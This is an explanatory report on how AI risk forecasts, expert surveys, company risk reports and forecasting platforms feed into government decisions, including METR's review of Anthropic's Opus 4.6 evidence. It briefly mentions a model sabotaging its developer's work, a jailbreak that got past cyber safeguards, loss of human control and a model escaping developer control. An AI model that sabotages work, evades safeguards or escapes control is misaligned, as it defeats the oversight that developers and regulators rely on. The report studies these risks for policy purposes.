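METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Evidence from public use can't inform a release decision, though, because it exists only after the release.

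The review wasn't fully independent, because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use this right and removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

The blogger Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for later models. He thought other companies' processes were worse, so a company that published less might have escaped this criticism only because nobody could see its evidence. Anthropic had called the results of the April survey consistent with Mythos Preview being unable to replace an entry-level researcher. Zvi objected that the survey needed to rule out the possibility that the model could replace one, and it didn't.

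Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a full reply to METR. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report by disclosing the missing answer and by adding that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools.

The system cards contain a partial defence. Anthropic admitted that Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone" and promised a report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work, as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also already had the required security in place. The opposite survey result would therefore have required little extra from the company, so staff had less reason to shade their answers. But the public couldn't read the sabotage report until after the model launched.

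### How this evidence reaches public authorities

In the EU, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it reached that decision, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. A staff survey could be part of that explanation. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both the EU Code and California's SB 53, and in the June card the company discusses its threshold decisions under this framework together with those under its own policy.

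The company doesn't have to wait for an answer before releasing the model, so officials may only be able to question the evidence afterwards. To assess a survey like February's, they would need the questionnaire, the first answers and notes of any follow-up, because a summary that reported only "0 of 16" would leave out the most important facts. The Commission couldn't impose fines over general-purpose models until August 2026, six months after the release of Opus 4.6. Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any cite a staff survey.

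California's law relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state could therefore challenge a misleading account of a survey, but it doesn't approve models before release. The law also doesn't require an independent audit, so a review like METR's still depends on the company's cooperation.

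Government testers also receive some of this evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.5 before its release. According to Anthropic, they would receive a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's abilities. Officials could use that report to decide what to test next, but Anthropic made the release decision itself.

There appears to be no public case of an authority allowing, delaying or restricting a release because of a forecast or survey. The clearest case of a government stopping a model already on sale is the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed a reported jailbreak. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June cited national-security authorities, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

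According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written evidence. In the system card, dated three days before the letter, Anthropic had judged that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. It based that judgement on tests and attempted attacks on the safeguards, not on a staff survey, and the dispute wasn't about whether the model could replace a researcher.

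## Expert panels and surveys in official reports on AI

Governments also get forecasts from outside the companies, mainly through official reports on the state of AI. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and whose secretariat includes the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February, with technical advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In his foreword, Bengio writes that the new edition draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

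### Forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

Several of the forecasts in the chapter on AI in 2030 come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, whose members answer new questions about AI roughly every month. The panel gave a 50% chance that models would solve 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. It expected that by the end of 2030 AI would use 7.4% of US electricity and self-driving vehicles would still be in limited use.

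Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot survey on whether AI could speed up its own development. Respondents estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The conditional estimate is useful to officials because it ties the forecast to a development they can watch for.

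Among these forecasts, only the pilot survey shows readers any disagreement. The electricity forecast is a single figure, given to a decimal place with no range, which leaves out the spread in the experts' answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's working paper, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between people. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

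Bengio and colleagues use words rather than numbers to describe how experts disagree about the most serious risks. They write that some experts find it implausible that humans could lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. A minister can't tell from this whether the experts are evenly split or one side is a small minority. The section on biological weapons has no pooled forecast, although the institute had published one the year before.

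The report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't link any forecast to a decision. Governments have mostly repeated its findings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, for example, states that progress could slow, plateau or continue, and notes that the report makes no specific recommendations. No government appears to have cited a LEAP forecast as its reason for a compute threshold or a decision about a model's release.

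### The OECD's scenarios

Bengio and colleagues base their longer-term outlook on four scenarios from the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which experts helped to develop. In the first, progress stalls, and AI in 2030 can do much of what it could in 2025 but is still unreliable. In the other three, progress slows, continues or accelerates. In the acceleration scenario, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work by 2030. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For instance, passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after about 1960, while DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially for two decades.

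The OECD judges all four scenarios plausible and doesn't say which is most likely. This is a defensible way to present deep disagreement, since a false consensus would be worse, but it limits how officials can use the result. They can make a plan that works in all four scenarios without knowing the probabilities, but a regulator with money for only one kind of preparation has to guess them. The UK's Government Office for Science took a similar approach around the time of the 2023 summit, when it published five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints.

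Scenarios also become outdated. In the OECD's first scenario, AI stays at roughly its 2025 level, and models have already improved on that. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

### How LEAP works

LEAP began in the summer of 2025 and is due to run for three years. It had 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy when the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) announced it that November. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants give probabilities, or a range of values or dates with a probability for each, and many also write down their reasons. The institute usually reports each group's median.

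LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, had answers from 277 experts, a high participation rate of 82% if the panel already had 339 members. That rate covers only people who had agreed to join, so it doesn't show how many declined the original invitation. Only 120 of the 277 were computer scientists or worked in industry, while 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. A median for "AI experts" is therefore largely the view of people who study AI's effects rather than build it.

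Surveying the same people again helps distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who is on the panel. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question from the first wave about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These small shifts mask larger individual changes in both directions. Among all the participants who answered twice, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

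LEAP also shows how easily a forecast can be misreported. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what share of panellists would pick each as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A panellist could answer 23% because they give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect everyone to recognise it if it comes, or because they are sure progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. One critic also complained that even the "slow" scenario described near-human-level AI, which left people who expected a plateau without a suitable option.

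*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a later wave. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, and argues that the institute's blog post on when AI would out-forecast superforecasters lost the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but officials are more likely to read the blog post than the full report.

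In its ninth wave, the panel began to forecast government actions as well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, participants estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. A government that used this forecast to decide whether to restrict a model would be relying partly on a prediction of its own decision.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

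AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys many more people but much less often. It asked almost identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so readers can compare the answers over time (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). For the 2023 survey, it recruited people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It received 2,778 responses, up from 738 the year before.

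About 15% of the people the researchers contacted took part. They found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates, but they couldn't check whether people with strong views about the future of AI were more willing to answer.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of dates and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The well-known date of 2047 is where the average curve reaches 50%. LEAP reports a median instead, so the two methods would produce different years even from identical opinions.

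The survey's results depended heavily on wording. Its date for machines doing every task better than people was 2047, but its date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Logically, the dates should be almost the same, because a machine that does every task better than a person can also do every job. Even at a 10% chance, the dates were ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. Sarma and colleagues report that even with the same definition, a different framing can move the answer by ten to 15 years. For example, the survey asked some people for the probability by a given year and others for the year by which the probability would reach a given level.

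Such details are easily lost, even in their own review. In one passage, they describe the 2047 question as asking when machines could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The AI Impacts question set a much higher bar, so a reader relying on this passage would think researchers expected much weaker AI to take until 2047.

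The other weakness is delay. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026. In July 2025, a forum user looking for results newer than those from 2023 started the thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the new ones "should be out soon". In early 2026, the latest large expert survey available to Sarma and colleagues was still the one from October 2023.

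A delay like this matters more because AI is changing quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of software task that AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it grows eightfold in 21 months, so the technology whose prospects respondents judged in December 2024 had changed a great deal by the time their answers were published. LEAP publishes its results faster, with its second wave closing in mid-September 2025 and coming out on 10 November.

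### How accurate the panels have been

LEAP's questions on METR's time horizons tested its forecasts unusually quickly. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists to forecast the longest horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results.

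| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which was already above the public's forecast. The record can't fall, so the experts' median will also be too low if any model beats that result by 18 minutes before the end of December.

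The experts seem to have extended the old trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the rate Bengio and colleagues quote. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would pass six hours by the end of the year. The experts' median of 2030 for eight-hour tasks is harder to explain. If they were right about 2026 and the seven-month trend continued, a model would reach eight hours in autumn 2027. Reaching it in 2030 implies that the doubling time will lengthen to about three years. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the two medians may also come from different people, and few respondents check that their answers to separate questions agree.

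The official report also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time, and that on the current trend it would manage tasks of several hours by 2027. Mythos managed tasks of that length three months after the report was published. According to Sarma and colleagues, the first edition needed two updates within a year because AI was advancing too fast for an annual report to keep up.

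The FrontierMath forecast looks too low as well. The panel did not expect models to have an even chance of solving three-quarters of the easier problems until 2030. By September 2026, Epoch AI considered even the hardest tier of the benchmark saturated. The Forecasting Research Institute itself wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

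In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, forecast catastrophic risks and nearer events. The tournament lasted four months, had four stages, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate predictions, according to Rose Hadshar. When the institute scored the first short-term questions in September 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. In the later laboratory trial with novices, superforecasters' predictions were closer to the result than virologists', so neither group is the safer choice for every question about AI.

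Panels have erred in the other direction too. In that trial, the clearest case, every group of forecasters expected AI models to help the novices far more than they did. A smaller example comes from a public survey about AI in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks but too high on how much the public would care about AI.

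Regulators can't correct panel forecasts by assuming that experts always underestimate progress on test scores and overestimate effects in the wider world. Respondents to the same 2025 survey underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Too few questions have been scored to establish such a pattern, and the ones that resolve first are mostly about benchmarks, which are easy to score and only loosely related to harm.

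*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forecasts harm directly, and its forecast can be checked by the end of 2030. It used a Delphi process, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged that, if nothing much changed, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. With practical countermeasures, they judged that five risks would still have a more than 10% chance.

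If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers the figure, and losses of $100 billion are enough to count as catastrophic. Even so, these estimates are far more alarming than those of most panels. Five years without a catastrophe would be substantial evidence against them, but not against the epidemic forecasts.

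### Why the years for human-level AI differ

Reputable surveys and forecasting platforms put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) anywhere from 2030 to the next century.

| Who answered | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Public survey on AI in 2025 | AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AI meets the platform's own AGI criteria | about 2033 |
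| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations can be fully automated | 2116 |

Part of the spread comes from different definitions of AGI. LEAP counts a commercial system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet, partly because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a platform needs a narrow target that somebody can check.

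Other definitions use different criteria. One scores models on ten areas of human cognition, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Another, "transformative AI", requires changes to society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Sarma and colleagues sort these into three stages: an ability first exists somewhere, companies build it into widely used products, and it changes the economy or society in ways that statistics can show. The stages can be decades apart. Factories in the United States took two to four decades to turn electricity into higher productivity across whole sectors, although software spreads faster. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. A regulator concerned about bioweapons needs to know when an ability will first exist, since a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widespread,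 while a labour ministry can wait for signs of the third stage.

LEAP's headline year of 2050 also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance, so without the assumption the probability by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so on a straight line between the two dates the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Dropping the assumption therefore moves the date by about seven years, though this is approximate because it combines medians that may belong to different people.

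Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between the two dates. LEAP leaves out physical work, so on that point its test is easier than the one in the 2023 survey. Its experts also answered two and a half years later, after a period of rapid progress. Both differences should make LEAP's date earlier, but it is three years later. Requiring most panellists to agree may push the date back somewhat. The panel's large share of economists and policy researchers may also push it back, if they are more sceptical than people who work on AI.

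The 2025 survey's forecast of 2030 and AI Impacts' forecast of 2047 are an even better comparison because the events are so similar. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says the 2025 survey's definition also seemed to include robotics, which would make it almost the same as that of AI Impacts. But the respondents were very different. AI Impacts surveyed published researchers. In the 2025 survey, 73% of those who answered said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of these had five years or less. Three-quarters gave a more than 10% chance that AI at this level would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Some of the 17-year gap may reflect news between the two surveys, but much of it probably comes from who was asked.

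Forecasters can also disagree when none of this applies. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Murphy and colleagues found a comparable gap between their panel and the heads of AI companies, whose warnings of imminent superintelligence go far beyond what most of the experts expect. The gap could mean that the company heads know more or that they exaggerate, as with the companies' forecasts of their own risk.

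### The case against relying on one method

Sarma and colleagues conclude that no single method is good enough to plan around, because each has different weaknesses. Surveys reach people who know the technology, but those people have no track record of forecasting AGI. Past predictions also tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were made, although the evidence for this comes from a small sample. Forecasting platforms update faster, but their good record is on short-term, precise questions.

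Models based on computing power make their assumptions visible, which surveys don't, but they have a different weakness in that changing a few inputs can shift the answer by 20 years. The best-known model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates how much computation the human brain performs and projects when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount for training. Its median was about 2050. Analysts who put newer data on algorithms and computing power into such models now get about 2030.

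Using several methods helps most when they disagree, because the disagreement shows which assumption to examine. Agreement is harder to interpret. Surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all shifted towards earlier dates in recent years, and Sarma and colleagues see this as a stronger signal than a shift in any one of them. That is reasonable, but the methods aren't independent. Survey respondents read about the compute models, platform users read the surveys, and all three methods respond to the same new releases. If recent AI models look more impressive in demonstrations than they are in practice, all three could shift too far towards early dates.

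They advise governments to use forecasts to choose which situations to prepare for, and not to build a policy around one date. Defence planners already prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. In exercises RAND ran with policy specialists in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Using forecasts this way suits emergency plans and research budgets, which can cover several futures at once. It helps less when a legislator has to write a single number into a law, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

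## Forecasting platforms built for government

Intelligence agencies in the United States, and later in Britain, have tried to set up platforms that work more like a standing service, in which officials put questions to a large crowd that updates its forecasts as news arrives. A yearly report covers only the questions its writers chose, and some of its forecasts are out of date by the time an official reads them.

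### The intelligence community's market and tournament

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Its partner was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the agencies. Analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

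From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also funded Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a tournament in which research teams competed to get the best forecasts from members of the public. The forecasts came from "prediction polls", in which people state a probability directly instead of trading. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened), grouped them into teams, and gave extra weight to the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters.

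The tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the market's, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* corrects the common claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. Part of the lead over the analysts' market came from how the project's best method combined the forecasts. When the project's forecasters traded on a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts did on theirs, even though the analysts worked on a classified network.

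Ordinary intelligence reports are harder to compare with the market because they mostly use words instead of numbers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, turned each into a question and posted it on the market. In their invented example, a report expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of internal violence, and the matching market question asks whether fighting between two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market was 11.4 percentage points closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates.

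The five readers had also given their own forecasts before and after reading each report. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and found that these forecasts were about as accurate as the market's.

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
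| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading it | 0.150 |

The reports, as these readers understood them, did no better than a constant answer of 50%, which scores 0.25. Mandel doubts that the reports were so poor. Extracting a single probability from a long document is difficult, and the readers' estimates closely followed their own opinions. In Mandel's table, the readers' scores improved after they read the reports, but Stastny and Lehner, who measured error differently, found no average improvement. The comparison therefore shows that the market roughly matched experienced analysts working alone, but not that it beat the reports.

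Neither project became part of normal intelligence work. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, took over the market for a time, then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their job of researching new ones, and funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports in total. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the poll results in a finished report.

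### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

On a separate series of platforms, outside volunteers answered forecasting questions about technology and security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, ran Foretell. Its successor, INFER, was based at a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies. INFER aimed to give early warning to policymakers, among whom it listed the intelligence community and the Departments of Defense and State. RAND took over INFER in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

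Anyone could apply to the platform in about five minutes, and there were no minimum requirements. The platform measured accuracy with the Brier score and ranked forecasters by their performance relative to others. RAND also selected 50 "Pros" from the top performers, and they consistently beat the wider crowd in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

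Rankings can mislead when people answer few questions. On a leaderboard on the platform's *Artificial Intelligence* page, seven of the top ten forecasters had answered only one question. A relative score also can't show whether the crowd as a whole forecast accurately. Outsiders could check this, because the platform's archive preserves the outcomes of 298 questions and how the crowd's forecast on each one changed over time.

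The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed, and only its archive remains. Over seven seasons, 3,433 people made about 201,000 forecasts on the platform and its predecessors. RAND gave no reason in its closing notice.

While it ran, the initiative's forecasts went mainly to RAND's own researchers. The project closest to compute policy studied whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, despite US export controls. The researchers compared the crowd's forecasts with those of RAND analysts and planned to use them in policy proposals. An unnamed US government client also received forecasts on several security topics, including Chinese AI. RAND said these forecasts informed research and raised awareness, but it named no decision that a forecast had changed.

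Forecasts can also reach policy through the people who make them, though any such influence leaves almost no evidence. Lennart Heim, whose paper with Koessler defends compute thresholds, was a forecaster on the platform. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he explains that he checks whether an AI trend is linear or exponential, and that an exponential trend is the signal to alert policymakers.

### A question about 10^27 FLOP

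In September 2025, forecasters on the platform were asked whether a US entity, and separately a non-US entity, would train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. That amount of compute is a hundred times the EU's threshold and ten times California's. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the largest known model at the time was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

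So the largest run only had to double. At the four- to sixfold yearly growth that Sarma and colleagues estimate, that takes about five or six months, and the question allowed more than 20. In mid-December 2025, the crowd gave a US entity an 81% chance and a non-US one 55%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page. The two needn't add up to 100%, since both could happen. The 19% chance that no US entity would succeed is large if the trend holds. Some forecasters may have expected developers to rely more on forms of training that need less compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. Others may have doubted that anyone could confirm the compute figure.

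RAND's rules for settling the question gave precedence to a developer's own statement. If a developer released a model without one, the administrators would wait for an estimate from Epoch AI and accept it even if Epoch labelled it "Speculative". If Epoch had stopped publishing estimates, the administrators would consult experts or other research organisations. The rules didn't cover a model that Epoch looked at but couldn't estimate, though Epoch almost always has an estimate for the very largest models.

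Forecasters were therefore predicting Epoch's estimate as much as the training run. If a company used 8 × 10^26 FLOP and Epoch estimated 1.1 × 10^27, the answer would be yes. The question was about training, but the model had to have a publication date before June 2027. If a company finished a larger run in March and kept the model for internal use until July, the answer would be no. This matters to a regulator because an unreleased model can be dangerous if somebody steals it or it escapes its developer's control.

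Under the rules, RAND would also void the question if a model published before the question opened turned out to have used 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4's estimated compute was exactly half that amount. Since two standard ways of estimating compute can differ by a factor of two, one revised estimate could have voided the question.

RAND doesn't appear to have published how many people answered this question. The platform averaged about 490 forecasts per question over its lifetime, but that number includes every update, so a few dozen active participants could have produced it. RAND said its forecasts went to its researchers and the policymakers they support, but no public document seems to name an official who used this one. The platform closed before the question's end date, so RAND could have scored the answers only if a qualifying model appeared before the closure.

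The "non-U.S." answer would have been hard for an official to use in any case, because a model from France's Mistral would count the same as one from China's DeepSeek. An official reviewing chip exports to China needs the probability for China alone.

A similar question shows the risk of having a government decide the outcome instead of Epoch. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP before 2026. Its 32 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked the Biden order that required companies to report such training runs. The forecasters may have been right about the models, but the government no longer had a reporting system to confirm it.

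### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British platform, Cosmic Bazaar, is for government staff. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for standards in UK intelligence analysis, runs it to make that analysis more rigorous. When INFER (2023) announced a joint project, Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries.

A government forecasting platform can also be useful without precise probabilities. During the pandemic, officials worried that covid-19 was distracting them from slower or more distant dangers. According to a press report reposted on a Canadian military forum under the title *Maybe the US needs it's own 'forecasting tournament'*, answers to a question about Mozambique suggested that the jihadist threat there was greater than officials had thought. Others then investigated, and the warning proved correct.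 This is the clearest account of a government platform changing what analysts did, but it comes from officials describing their own programme, and the forecasts changed what they paid attention to rather than a policy.

In the joint project with INFER, both crowds were given the same questions, including some about AI. The results could have shown whether officials with inside knowledge forecast AI better than volunteers, but the organisers don't appear to have published the comparison. The UK government doesn't seem to have published Cosmic Bazaar's accuracy scores either. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice doesn't name Cosmic Bazaar, but it suggests the British government still wanted such a service.

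### Workshops and briefs

Platforms produce a number and leave somebody else to work out what to do about it. Several organisations have tried to supply that step.

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 people took part, some of them AI specialists and others Metaculus's professional forecasters. They started from four scenarios for 2030, identified developments that would lead to each, and forecast how likely various US policies were and what difference they might make.

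The participants gave a 15% chance to compute restrictions by 2027 and the same chance to compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026. They gave compute restrictions by 2025 a 30% chance if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. The organisers set a low bar for such a catastrophe, which only had to lead a senior leader of a permanent UN Security Council member to express concern in public.

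That October, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order seems to fit the reporting policy that the group had given only a 15% chance, although one event can't show that a forecast was bad. A typical question also had only five or six respondents, so the median was the opinion of one or two of them.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. One group gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 without compute restrictions, and 68% with them. The workshop's median estimate of the number at the forefront when transformative AI arrives was four, with an upper quartile of seven. The two questions may have used different dates and definitions, and different people probably answered them. A policymaker who read only the first result would expect a law to have to cover many more companies than one who read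 only the second.

Metaculus concluded that participants were most optimistic about restricting how programs can call AI models and about controlling exports of the models. Participants put the probability that AI programs would improve themselves at 90% without the first policy and 67% with it. As with the epidemic forecasts, the gap isn't necessarily the policy's effect. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

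The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, published five forecasts for a competition launched in February 2026 and asked outsiders to write the policy advice. The forecasts covered subjects such as AI agents, jobs and autonomous weapons. The centre also provided a four-page template like those officials use to brief ministers. Entrants had to set out the options and recommend one to a named political leader. They submitted 29 briefs, including one on preventing deaths from a disease outbreak linked to a language model.

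The organiser describes policy as two predictions: what the future will probably look like and how an intervention would change it. The Swift Centre's forecasts covered the first, so the entrants had to judge what their recommendations would achieve. The judges had experience in fields such as national security and AI policy, so they could tell whether a brief looked useful, but not whether its predictions were right. The organisers promised to help the best entrants reach decision-makers, but haven't reported that any government adopted a recommendation.

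RAND and Metaculus have proposed a more continuous process. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman recommend starting with scenarios, breaking them down into signs that would show which one is coming true, and asking forecasters only about the signs most worth knowing. Analysts would then revise the scenarios as the forecasts change and brief policymakers in time for their planning cycle. This would give probabilities to scenarios like the OECD's, which have none. But RAND did the work through its forecasting initiative, which has now closed.

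### Why officials leave forecasts unused

The best evidence on what keeps such projects from becoming permanent programmes comes from Samotin and colleagues' 25 interviews with officials who knew the intelligence market or the tournament. The researchers asked what would make the projects permanent, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Fifteen people pointed to bureaucratic incentives, 14 to a lack of interest in probabilities, and 12 to ignorance of how accurate the platforms were. Only two mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and two that the methods were hard to understand. The ranking is rough, because the researchers found most interviewees through contacts in forecasting and counted an answer under an obstacle if any one researcher thought it fitted.

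Accountability affected people's incentives to use the market. One official thought that middle managers feared numerical forecasts because they would leave a record of mistakes. Another called the method disruptive because a junior analyst's forecast counts as much as a senior one's. Nobody's job depended on using the market, and one analyst had assumed it was for bored colleagues without enough work.

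Other complaints concerned the questions. One interviewee said that most important foreign-policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This is only partly true for AI regulation. An official deciding whether to prepare for a 10^27 FLOP model would probably do the same at either probability, but one hiring inspectors would act differently if the forecast were 40 models rather than 20. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, blames the tournaments' design. Their organisers wanted to test accuracy, so they chose questions that were quick to write and easy to settle. The memo recommends that the officials who will use a forecast help write the question.

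Writing precise forecasting questions can be difficult in AI policy, where the commitments that matter are often vague. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to draft a question on whether AI companies would break their safety promises. Anthropic had promised security that made it "unlikely" that criminals and similar attackers could steal a model, but its policy didn't define the word. Without a definition, forecasters can't predict whether the company will keep the promise, and nobody can settle the question afterwards.

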